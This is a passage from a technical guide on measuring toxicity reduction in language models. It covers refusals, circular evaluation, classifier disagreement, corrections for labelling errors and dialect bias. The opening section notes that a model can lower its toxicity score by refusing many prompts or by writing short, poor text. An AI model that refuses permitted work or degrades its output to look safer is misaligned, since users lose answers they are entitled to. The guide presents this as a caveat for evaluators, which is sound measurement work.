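### Refusals, empty outputs and unusable text

Most measures label a refusal or an empty output as non-toxic. Suppose a chatbot answers all 100 prompts in a test and 10 answers are toxic. After suppression, it refuses 40 prompts, and 6 of its 60 answers are toxic. The toxic share of all outputs has fallen from 10 to 6 percent, but the toxic share of answers is still 10 percent. The first figure measures how much toxic text users will see, and the second shows whether the model has become less toxic when it answers. An evaluator should report both, along with the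 number of refusals.

A model can also get a lower toxicity score by writing poor text. Jain and colleagues found that the smallest Bloomz model had the lowest average toxicity of the multilingual models they compared across all languages. Its outputs averaged only 96 characters, and the researchers suspect that it scored low because its completions were short and poor.

A method that can steer both toward and away from toxicity needs a different check. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods could produce toxic or non-toxic text as required. Simply instructing the model achieved 50.25 percent accuracy while producing only 0.5 percent of the required toxic texts, because almost everything it wrote was non-toxic and that was the right answer half the time. The choice of summary score also affected the ranking of the better methods.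 The paper's own method had higher accuracy than an older one, DExperts (78.3 against 76.9 percent), but a lower F1 (0.552 against 0.585).

A low toxicity score therefore needs to be reported with at least one measure of quality. *UniDetox* (2025) reports perplexity and diversity, the latter being the number of distinct single words, word pairs and word triples in the continuations, divided by their length. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) also describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini sees all 25 continuations of a prompt and rates the set from 1 to 5 for toxicity, fluency and diversity.

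A model can become less capable and still write fluent text. When Welbl and colleagues filtered their training data most strictly, human ratings of grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt changed by no more than four percentage points. But accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. An unfiltered model less than a third of the size scored 41.9 percent. Evaluators therefore need to measure how well a model does its intended job as well as how fluently it writes, for example by counting the share of questions a customer-service bot answers correctly.

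### What to report

A score also needs a margin of error. HELM uses 1,000 prompts with five continuations each. If 10 percent of outputs are toxic and all 5,000 are independent, the 95 percent margin is about 0.8 percentage points. If the five continuations of a prompt always get the same label, there are effectively only 1,000 observations, and the margin is about 1.9 points. The actual margin is usually between these two values.

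Evaluators can estimate the margin of error by bootstrapping. They draw prompts at random with replacement, keep each prompt's continuations together, and recalculate the difference between the scores with and without suppression. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of these differences form the interval. The interval accounts for random variation in the sample, but not for errors in the toxicity measure.

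This interval differs from the standard deviations that some papers print beside expected maximum toxicity. Gehman and colleagues report 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.22 for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. The 0.22 describes how much maximum toxicity varies from prompt to prompt. With 77,272 prompts, the standard error of the average is less than 0.001.

A reader needs the following to interpret a toxicity score or repeat the test:

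- the written definition of toxicity
- the measure and its version, including the full prompt for a judge model
- the date of scoring
- the threshold, and whether a score exactly on it counts
- the formula for the summary and the number of continuations per prompt
- the sampling settings and maximum length, and the treatment of unfinished words or sentences
- the prompt set, the number of prompts, and whether the measure saw them
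- the number of refusals and empty outputs, and how the evaluator counted them
- the results for fluency and usefulness
- the uncertainty of the scores and of the difference between them

Most of this fits into a short paragraph. With invented results, it could read:

> We used Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity and scored the outputs with an archived version of Detoxify on 3 November 2026. For each of 1,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, we drew 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens at temperature 1, removed unfinished sentences, and scored each continuation without its prompt. The share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more fell from 40 percent (95 percent interval 37 to 43) to 22 percent (19 to 25), a difference of 18 points (15 to 21). Empty outputs, which we counted as non-toxic, rose from 1 to 2 percent. Perplexity rose from 18 to 19, and accuracy on our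 question-answering test fell from 71 to 70 percent.

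## Comparing methods when method and measure use different definitions

In an invented example, a language model writes 100 outputs. Of these, 20 contain friendly swearing that uses words from a banned list, 10 are hostile and include a listed word, 10 are hostile without any listed word, and 60 are harmless. Method A bans the listed words, which removes the friendly swearing and makes the model reword 10 of the hostile outputs. Five of those become harmless, leaving 15 hostile outputs. Method B targets hostility regardless of vocabulary. It removes eight hostile outputs with listed words and eight without, leaving four, and doesn't change the friendly swearing.

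| What counts as toxic | No suppression | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any output with a listed word | 30 | 0 (−100%) | 22 (−27%) |
| Any hostile output | 20 | 15 (−25%) | 4 (−80%) |
| Either of these | 40 | 15 (−63%) | 24 (−40%) |

Method A scores better when toxicity is defined by a wordlist, and method B scores better when it is defined as hostility, even though both measures are accurate. Method A produces no listed words, so a tester who counts them has in effect chosen the winner in advance, because no other method can produce fewer.

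In the last row, which uses the broad definition, the ranking depends on the prompts. Method A leaves 15 outputs that count as toxic, and method B leaves four plus all the friendly swearing. A is ahead with 20 friendly outputs, but B would be ahead with 10 or fewer. Prompts from a gaming forum would therefore favour A, and prompts from business letters would favour B.

The choice of definition would not matter for a method that removed the same share of every kind of output. If method C removed 80 percent of each kind, including friendly swearing, its score would fall by 80 percent in every row. Rankings reverse when methods act on different kinds of text and the measures count those kinds differently.

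### A word filter scored by Perspective

Gehman and colleagues, for example, compared their word filter, built on Shutterstock's list, with methods trained using Perspective scores. They used Perspective to score all of them.

One comparison method was further training on non-toxic text. Another, attribute conditioning, added a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker before each training document, then added the "non-toxic" marker before every prompt. A third, vocabulary shifting, learned how strongly each token was associated with toxic documents and adjusted the logits accordingly. The table leaves out PPLM, which had fewer continuations per prompt.

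| Method | Source of its definition | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | None | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Attribute conditioning | Perspective | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Word filter | Shutterstock's list | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Vocabulary shifting | Perspective | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Further training | Perspective | 0.59 | 0.23 |

On toxic prompts, the filter cut toxicity probability by 8 percent and further training cut it by 33 percent. The team did not report how many outputs contained a listed word for any method. The filter would almost certainly have had the fewest, with a figure near zero, but the published results don't show how close further training would have come.

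The two measures partly overlap. Among the test prompts, Perspective scores and the frequency of swear words had a correlation of 0.43. Filtering out swear words can therefore lower the Perspective score a little, but plenty of the text that Perspective scores as toxic contains no swearing.

Further training also had an advantage over the filter. The team chose the training documents from the 2 percent of its web collection with the lowest Perspective scores, all at or below 0.032. The model thus learned to imitate text that Perspective scores as low in toxicity, and the team then used Perspective to score the model's output.

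This advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Attribute conditioning and vocabulary shifting also learned from Perspective scores, and they did about as well as the filter. Sharing a definition did not guarantee a good score here, so the way a method uses its definition must matter a great deal. A second measure would have helped show how much of further training's lead came from the shared definition, which is still unknown.

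### DExperts and circular evaluation

Hartmann and colleagues name DExperts as an example of circular evaluation, in which the method and the measure share a source and therefore share that source's errors. DExperts is useful to examine because its developers tested it with both Perspective and human raters.

The method, which Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced in *DExperts*, runs three language models side by side. The base model is the one whose toxicity the tester wants to reduce. A second model, the expert, has had extra training on non-toxic comments, and a third, the anti-expert, has had extra training on toxic ones. At each token the method combines their logits:

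new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

α sets the strength of the adjustment, and the team used 2. In the earlier referee example, the base model gives "idiot" a logit of 1. Suppose the expert's logits for "professional" and "mystery" match the anti-expert's, but the expert gives "idiot" a logit of 0 and the anti-expert gives it 1.5. The new logit for "idiot" is 1 + 2 × (0 − 1.5) = −2, and its probability falls from 24 percent to about 2 percent.

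DExperts gets its definition of toxicity from its training comments, which come from one of Jigsaw's public competitions and were labelled by people. The team counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none had. This gave about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones, and left out the disputed comments in between. Hartmann and colleagues write that DExperts was trained on labels made by Perspective, but the DExperts paper describes human labels, so the evaluation is less circular than they suggest. Perspective did not choose the training comments, though it was trained on labels from people who followed much the same instructions.

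Liu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. They compared their method with others, including GeDi, which uses a language model trained on toxic and non-toxic text to estimate whether each possible next token indicates toxic or non-toxic text.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output |
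|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no suppression | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Non-toxic expert on its own | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| Further training on text with low Perspective scores | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts without the non-toxic expert | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 |

Circularity does not appear to have decided the ranking. Further training used text selected with Perspective, so circularity should have put it first, but it came well behind DExperts at almost the same perplexity. The non-toxic expert, trained on the same 1.4 million comments that DExperts uses, barely lowered the score on its own. Most of the effect came from contrasting it with the toxic model.

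These comparisons make a purely circular result unlikely, but they don't rule out errors that Jigsaw's raters passed on to both DExperts and Perspective. If raters tended to mark harmless mentions of gay people as toxic, for instance, the anti-expert would steer DExperts away from such mentions, and Perspective would give its output a lower toxicity score as a result.

As an independent check, the team hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each of 120 prompts, the team compared DExperts with four alternatives (plain GPT-2, PPLM, further training and GeDi), using two pairs of continuations per alternative, which made 960 comparisons. Three people judged which continuation in each pair was less toxic, or whether the two were equal.

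People picked DExperts as less toxic more often than each of the four alternatives. Against plain GPT-2, it won about 10 percent more often than it lost. This result isn't directly comparable to the 75 percent fall in toxicity probability, because toxicity probability covers 25 continuations per prompt, while the raters compared single continuations. If all prompts carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.520 would mean that about 3 percent of GPT-2's continuations were toxic, and 0.128 would mean about 0.5 percent for DExperts, so most pairs would contain no toxic text.

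The human check, which did not use Perspective, therefore supports the claim that DExperts reduces toxicity, but it gives little information about the size of the reduction. Because every pair included DExperts, the check also does not rank the alternatives among themselves, or show whether people would place GeDi ahead of further training, as Perspective's scores did.

A method's implementation sometimes matters more than the test's definition of toxicity. PPLM scored 0.17 on non-toxic prompts in Gehman and colleagues' study, but when Liu and colleagues ran it on a larger GPT-2 with different settings, it scored 0.518, almost the same as with no suppression. Both teams used Perspective with a threshold of 0.5. Perspective's model may have changed between the two studies, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, because other methods still scored far below the unmodified model.

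DExperts also lets a tester separate the method from its definition of toxicity, because it can be trained on little data. In one experiment, the team trained the expert and anti-expert on only 40,960 tokens each (about 650 comments for the toxic side). Toxicity still fell to about GeDi's level after roughly three minutes of training on one chip. A tester could have people label a few hundred comments under each of two definitions, train an expert and anti-expert for each definition, and score all the outputs under both. That would show how much a mismatch worsens the results while everything else about the method stays the same.

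### Heads chosen by toxic words

The invented example might suggest that any method built from a wordlist will look good on a wordlist and poor on everything else. An experiment with attention heads shows otherwise. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that gather information from earlier words and add it to the model's internal activations. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, looked for the heads in Mistral-7B that contribute most to toxic vocabulary:

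1. They had another model, Llama 3.1, pick the toxic words out of Mistral's own responses, and they kept some of these words aside for testing.
2. Mistral stores a direction for every token, which it uses to turn activations into logits. For each head, an algorithm found the toxic word whose direction best matched the head's output over many prompts. It then looked for the word that best matched what was left over, and repeated this, typically for 50 rounds.
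3. They ranked the heads by how much of the variation in their output these words could explain.
4. While Mistral wrote, they reversed the sign of the output from the top 8, 16 or 32 heads. Eight heads are 0.8 percent of the total.

The team then measured toxicity in two ways. They used a RoBERTa-based classifier to assess whole responses and a program to count the words that had not been used to choose the heads. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, with the instruction "Please complete the text, but don't say anything nice", and from TET, a set designed to provoke toxic answers.

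| Heads reversed | RealToxicityPrompts, classifier | RealToxicityPrompts, held-out words | TET, classifier | TET, held-out words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −17% | 0% | −17% | −20% |
| 16 | −33% | −22% | −32% | −35% |
| 32 | −34% | −28% | −51% | −44% |

With 16 or 32 heads, both measures lead to the same conclusion. With eight heads on RealToxicityPrompts, the classifier flagged 17 percent fewer responses as toxic, but the held-out words were as common as before. A tester who tried only eight heads and counted only the held-out words would have concluded that the method failed.

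General damage to the model probably did not cause these reductions. When the team reversed the same number of randomly chosen heads, toxicity stayed about the same or rose. On RealToxicityPrompts, reversing 32 random heads typically raised the classifier's count by 13 percent and the word-based count by 21 percent.

Basile and colleagues also compared their way of choosing heads with a simpler one, the Logit Lens, which picks the heads that give toxic words the highest logits. At eight heads, the better method depends on the measure. On TET, the Logit Lens reduced toxic responses slightly more by the classifier (19 against 17 percent), but the new method reduced them much more by held-out words (20 against 11 percent). On RealToxicityPrompts, the new method had a clear lead by the classifier, and the Logit Lens had a one-point lead by words. Both of the Logit Lens's leads are too small to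 be meaningful, so the results on each set of prompts are better read as a tie on one measure and a win for the new method on the other. By the classifier, the new method led on both sets at 16 and 32 heads.

The classifier did not use the wordlist, so its results are good evidence that the effect extended beyond the chosen words. The held-out words are a weaker check because they seem to come from the same Llama 3.1 extraction as the words used to select the heads, so both sets depend on what that model labeled toxic. The held-out result still rules out the simplest kind of failure, in which a model replaces the words used to build the method with similar ones.

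### Two measures that share a definition

Many studies report results from a second classifier to show that their findings don't depend on the first. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) does this for a method based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a language model's activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers fed it a string of profane and derogatory terms, noted which features responded, and discarded those whose descriptions were unrelated to toxicity. To suppress toxicity, they subtracted a multiple of a feature's direction from the language model's activations.

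They scored the outputs with Detoxify on the 1,199 "challenging" prompts. At the higher strengths, steering GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B in this way produced lower average toxicity than five other methods. In the main results, the methods ranked similarly whether they were compared by average toxicity or by the share of outputs scoring above 0.5.

As a further check, the team rescored some outputs with Perspective, and the scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Detoxify's. This is weaker support than it seems because the two classifiers were trained on closely related labels. The team also rescored only one configuration, Gemma with a single feature switched off, and did not rank the competing methods again.

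Two classifiers whose scores correlate highly on one method's outputs may still rank several methods differently. A correlation of 0.91 means one classifier's scores account for about 83 percent of the variation in the other's. If one method turned open insults into condescension and the classifiers scored condescension differently, they could rank that method differently even if their scores correlated highly on other methods' outputs.

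The choice of comparison methods is better evidence that Detoxify did not favor the new sparse-autoencoder method. LM-Steer was trained on the Jigsaw competition data that was also used to train Detoxify. Two other methods were trained on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts generated with PPLM, whose classifier was trained on Jigsaw data as well. The sparse-autoencoder method started from a string of swear words, so its definition of toxicity was further from Detoxify's than theirs were, but it still scored better. That result means little for GPT-2 Small, because nearly all its output at high strengths was no longer fluent, but Gemma's output stayed fluent.

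*UniDetox* solves a different part of the problem by comparing methods that learned what to avoid from the same 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. A difference between these methods therefore cannot come from one having been given a more favorable definition of toxicity. They include LM-Steer, a version of DExperts and the paper's own method. The paper's method trains a copy of GPT-2 XL on the hate speech, then samples text to which the ordinary model assigns a much higher probability than the hateful copy does. It then trains other models on this text.

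The comparison also tests whether the narrow definition applies to subjects that the hate-speech examples did not cover. The ToxiGen prompts concern the same four subjects as those examples, plus physical and mental disability.

*UniDetox* uses Detoxify as its main measure and Perspective as its second. Neither supplied the method's training labels, so the test is less circular than the one for DExperts. But the two classifiers are poor checks on each other because both measure rudeness broadly, while the method was designed to suppress hateful statements about groups. A judge model with a written definition of hate speech would show whether the method suppressed the hate speech it was trained to suppress, and Detoxify would then show how far the effect spread to other kinds of toxicity.

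A second measure is more informative when it detects a different kind of toxicity. For example, Coalson and colleagues' classifier for implicit toxicity also showed that their method had an effect, but a smaller one than Detoxify showed.

### Rescoring different systems in the same way

Published results often come from different prompts, settings and classifiers, so comparing them directly proves little. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) reran 12 systems under the same conditions. Controlled text generation steers a model's output towards or away from a chosen attribute. The study covers sentiment, topic and required keywords. It doesn't cover toxicity, but several of the systems, including PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, have toxicity versions that work the same way.

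For sentiment, each system had to write positive and negative texts, and three classifiers judged how often it succeeded. The table shows the success rates, in percent, for five of the nine systems.

| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average of the three | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 | 97.4 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
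| PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

On the same outputs, GeDi ranks first when scored by DistilBERT or T5 but fourth when scored by DeBERTa. It ranks third if the evaluator averages the three classifiers and first if the evaluator combines them by vote. The choice of scoring method makes little difference further down the table, where PPLM ranks below the top three and above DExperts in every column. Over the full list, the rankings by average and by vote had a correlation of 0.98.

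The DeBERTa classifier misses many positive texts, which may explain GeDi's fall. On a benchmark of customer reviews, 98 percent of the texts it labelled positive were positive, but it found only 73 percent of the positive ones. A system whose positive texts are a little understated would lose points with such a classifier. The classifier might also have favoured the winner, Prior CTG, because the same researchers developed both. The topic results are evidence against this, since the same team's topic classifier gave Prior CTG its lowest score of the three and placed PPLM ahead of it.

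The keyword test shows that the definition of success can affect results even when no classifier is involved. Each system had to use four given keywords in a text, and a program looked for exact matches. When success required at least one keyword, Llama 2 with a plain instruction succeeded 89.8 percent of the time and Falcon, another language model, 63.6 percent. When it required all four, Llama 2 scored 27.6 percent and Falcon 28.8 percent. Llama 2's 26-point lead disappeared, although the outputs and the way keywords were matched stayed the same. The best system, C BART, scored 100 percent under both definitions.

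Lorandi and Belz also compared their figures with those in the original papers where the prompts matched, which gave eight pairs of results. The new figure was lower in five pairs and higher in three, and the correlation between the two sets was only 0.31. Part of the difference may come from the classifiers, since the original papers each used one and the new study averaged three. But Lorandi and Belz also generated new outputs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing the measure from the effect of changing the text.

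DExperts had the largest drop, from 95.4 to 50.5 percent. When half the targets are positive and half negative, a system that ignored the instruction would score about 50 percent. All three classifiers gave DExperts similarly low scores, but in the original tests it hit the target sentiment about 95 percent of the time in both directions. The new run most likely failed to apply the steering. Testing every system the same way can still be unfair if the setup breaks one of them, so researchers should check the outputs of a system that scores at chance level before ranking it last.

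An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of a measure should rescore saved outputs before generating new ones, but this is often impossible. Of 44 papers that met Lorandi and Belz's criteria for the type of control, only 10 came with public code and trained models.

### A grid for comparing methods

A grid with a row for each method and a column for each measure makes it easy to see which pairs share a definition. The evaluator writes a score in every cell and marks the cells where the method and measure have something in common. The example below includes the marks but leaves the scores blank. It assumes that the evaluator has split one wordlist in half and used the first half for both the word filter and the choice of attention heads.

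| Method | First half of the wordlist | Second half of the wordlist | Detoxify | Judge model with Jigsaw's definition | People asked only about hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | … | … | … | … | … |
| Word filter | … (same words) | … (same list) | … | … | … |
| Attention heads chosen by toxic words | … (same words) | … (same list) | … | … | … |
| Further training on text with low Perspective scores | … | … | … (related labels) | … (same definition) | … |
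| DExperts | … | … | … (same labels) | … (same definition) | … |
| *UniDetox*, trained on hate speech | … | … | … | … | … |

Perspective has no column because it is closing. Replacing it with Detoxify makes the problem worse for DExperts, because Detoxify was trained on data from the Jigsaw competition, including some of the comments used to train DExperts.

To fill in the grid, the evaluator generates one set of outputs per method from the same prompts and scores each set with every measure. Methods with adjustable strength should run at settings that give similar fluency, since otherwise the most aggressive setting will tend to score best. Each cell should give the share of toxic outputs and its margin of error. A percentage reduction alone would hide the measures' different starting totals, which were 30, 20 and 40 in the invented example.

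The fair comparison is between methods in the same column. A method that leads in both marked and unmarked cells is likely to be better. If it leads only in marked cells, where it shares words or labels with the measure, the evaluator has reason to doubt the test. A mark is only a warning, though, because a high score in a marked cell can still reflect a real improvement. DExperts scored well with Perspective, and people who had no part in its training labels also preferred its outputs.

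When unmarked columns disagree, the evaluator should report both rankings and not average the columns. In the invented example, method A's reductions on the wordlist and the hostility count average 63 percent, and method B's average 53 percent. A would rank first on the average even though it leaves 15 hostile outputs and B leaves four.

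## How labelling errors distort results after suppression

A measure based on the right definition can still misstate how much a method reduced toxicity, because every measure mislabels some text. These errors matter more after suppression, when little toxic text remains but there is at least as much harmless text as before that could be wrongly flagged.

### What imperfect labels do to a measured reduction

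Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of toxic outputs (its recall) and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others (its false-positive rate). A suppression method lowers the true share of toxic outputs from 10 to 0.5 percent. In 10,000 outputs, the classifier would flag 800 correctly and 180 wrongly before suppression, and 40 correctly and 199 wrongly after it. The measured share of toxic outputs would therefore fall from 9.8 to about 2.4 percent.

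| | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs | 1,000 | 50 |
| Toxic outputs flagged | 800 | 40 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 180 | 199 |
| All flagged outputs | 980 | 239 |

The measured toxicity rate falls from 9.8 to 2.4 percent, a cut of 76 percent, although the true cut is 95 percent. Suppression also raises the share of flagged outputs that are harmless from less than one in five to about five in six, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

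False positives also set a floor on the measured rate. If the method removed every toxic output, the classifier would still flag 2 percent of the text, so the measured reduction could not exceed 80 percent. This makes good methods hard to tell apart. A second method that left only 0.1 percent of outputs toxic, a fifth as many as the first, would have a measured rate of 2.1 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for the first. That difference is about as large as the margin of error on either figure.

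Pinterest has the same problem when it estimates how much of the content its users see breaks a policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* where 0.1 percent of content breaks a rule and the judge model wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. About half of the flagged content is then acceptable, and the estimate is nearly double the true rate. Missing a tenth of the violations would lower the estimate by only a tenth. The team therefore writes its prompts to minimize false positives, as long as recall stays high enough. An evaluator who expects a method to remove nearly all toxic text has the same reason to minimize false positives.

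A measure with low recall misses most toxic text, so it can give a rate of zero when toxic text remains. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model that caught roughly a fifth of the defects in an automated agent's conversations flagged none in one test. Without human labels, a zero from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate.

### Correcting the measured rate

An evaluator who knows the recall, r, and the false-positive rate, f, can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one:

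measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.0239 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) gives the correct rate of 0.5 percent. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models. The evaluator estimates r and f from texts that people have labelled.

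When toxicity is rare, the error-rate estimates have to be very precise. If the evaluator estimated the false-positive rate, f, at 1.5 percent instead of the true 2 percent, the corrected toxicity rate would be 1.1 percent, more than double the true rate. If the evaluator estimated f at 2.5 percent, the corrected rate would be negative. Estimating a 2 percent false-positive rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 harmless texts.

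The correction also assumes that r and f are the same with and without suppression. Suppose a method halves true toxicity, from 10 to 5 percent, but mostly removes open insults and leaves condescension, so that the classifier's recall falls from 80 to 40 percent. The measured rate drops from 9.8 to 3.9 percent, a cut of 60 percent. If the evaluator applies the old error rates to both figures, the corrected cut is 76 percent, which is further from the true cut of 50 percent than the uncorrected figure.

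Labelling errors can reverse the ranking of two models, and correcting for them can make the result worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judge models mark answers to exam questions from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but one judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points lower. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points lower, with a 95 percent interval for the difference entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, so a single pair of error rates fitted neither model.

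Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. An alternative method, PPI++, did better. It starts with the share of correct answers in a human-labelled sample from each model, then adjusts that share for the difference between the judge's marks on the sample and its marks on all the answers. It estimated a difference of 14.9 points, which was in the right direction but too large.

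Fiedler recommends reporting r − f for each model. This difference is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for a useless one. In biology, it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, low enough to cast doubt on any correction. In a toxicity test, the model with suppression and the model without it each need their own human labels.

### Human ratings in an early test of strong suppression

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found this pattern in practice in a 2021 study. Their model had 1.4 billion parameters and was not trained to follow instructions, so the study is weak evidence of how toxic current chatbots are. It is still useful because they combined several suppression methods until the automatic scores were close to zero, then asked people to rate the outputs.

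The first method used Perspective to filter the training data, the web collection C4. The team trained new models on the documents scoring at most 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which kept 85, 57 and 22 percent of the collection. The second method, an output filter, drew up to four continuations and returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third was PPLM.

For the output filter, the team trained a separate classifier based on BERT, so that Perspective would not both select the outputs and grade them. The two were still related, because the BERT classifier learned from Jigsaw's Civil Comments. These were Perspective's results for 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens:

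| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The team prepared 300 longer continuations per setting for human rating, oversampling high-scoring ones. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or unsure. The team dropped the unsure votes (about 1 percent), counted both toxic options as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and weighted the averages to correct for the oversampling. The raters often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the unmodified model and 0.48 overall.

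On average, methods that lowered the Perspective score also lowered the human toxicity rating, and stronger suppression generally lowered both further. This is good evidence that the methods reduced toxicity as people judged it.

Perspective's scores were much less reliable above 0.75. People found far fewer of these continuations toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as suppression got stronger. For the most strongly suppressed models, most of these continuations were false positives. A description of a beer containing the word "spiciness" scored 0.90, and an advertisement for music lessons containing "spiccato" scored 0.95. Both words begin with the letters of an ethnic slur, which may have misled the classifier.

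The study cannot give a precise error rate for the strongest suppression, which combined all three methods, because only three of the rated continuations scored 0.75 or more. The rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.49 for the unmodified model to 0.17 with both filters, but rose to 0.59 with PPLM, so not every method made Perspective less reliable. Some decline is expected when nearly all the outputs are harmless, since there is less real variation to rank.

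Many of the high scores that remained after suppression involved identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 percent of the unmodified model's continuations that scored above 0.5, compared with 30.2 percent for the model with the strictest training filter. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9 to 11.7 percent.

These percentages are not false-positive rates. In a rough check of 50 random continuations, one team member judged 32 percent to be false positives, 34 percent toxic and 34 percent unclear. The rise also does not show that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often. If suppression removes most openly abusive text, wrongly flagged mentions of gay people will make up a larger share of what is left, just as false positives did in the opening example.

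### Prompts in two dialects

Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in African-American English and White-aligned English as prompts. They scored the continuations with Perspective, and people rated 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. The standard errors of the average human ratings are in brackets.

| Measure and model | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
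|---|---|---|
| Perspective's toxicity probability, no suppression | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective's toxicity probability, strictest training filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human rating, no suppression | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Average human rating, strictest training filter | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to text generated from prompts in African-American English, before and after filtering. But people rated the continuations of the two kinds of prompt about equally toxic. The team took this as a sign that the automatic test alone was misleading, which is plausible because Perspective is known to flag this dialect too often.

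However, the human sample is too small to rule out a real difference. The gap of 0.01 in the unmodified model's ratings has a standard error of about 0.045, so the true gap could be from −0.08 to +0.10. Toxicity probability also covers 25 continuations per prompt, not one. If every prompt carried the same risk, 0.72 and 0.59 would mean about 5.0 and 3.5 percent of continuations were toxic. In the human ratings, the same ratio would be the difference between about 0.14 and 0.10, which is well within the margin of error.

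Even the fall from 0.11 to 0.02 after filtering is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The raters might also have shared some of Perspective's bias, because they were not instructed to take dialect into account.

### How the same errors enter the model

If a filter wrongly deletes harmless pages about gay people, a model trained on the remaining pages has fewer such examples to learn from. A test that uses the same classifier as the filter will not reveal this gap. Hartmann and colleagues criticize this circularity.

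Researchers look for this damage by measuring how well the model predicts existing text. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to each token in that text, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. An increase in loss of about 0.69 therefore doubles perplexity.

Welbl and colleagues' strictest training filter raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.52 on documents that Perspective scored 0.5 or more, which is largely the filter's purpose. The loss rose much less, from 2.30 to 2.47, on documents scoring below 0.1.

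But filtering increased the loss more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors was almost the same (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for the women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. The loss was already higher on tweets in African-American English than on White-aligned tweets (5.53 and 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

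The tweet result is harder to interpret than the Wikipedia result. Perspective scored 27.9 percent of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of the White-aligned ones. Some of the extra loss on the African-American English tweets could come from abusive tweets that the model was meant to predict less well, although Perspective's scores are biased.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, controlled for this better. They used White-aligned tweets that Perspective rated non-toxic, along with versions of the same tweets in African-American English. They also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. They tested four suppression methods on GPT-2 Medium: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter.

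PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets mentioning minority identities. Stronger suppression widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English without suppression, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at a high strength. The change looks less dramatic as a difference in loss, which grew from about 1.1 to 6.0, but it is still very large.

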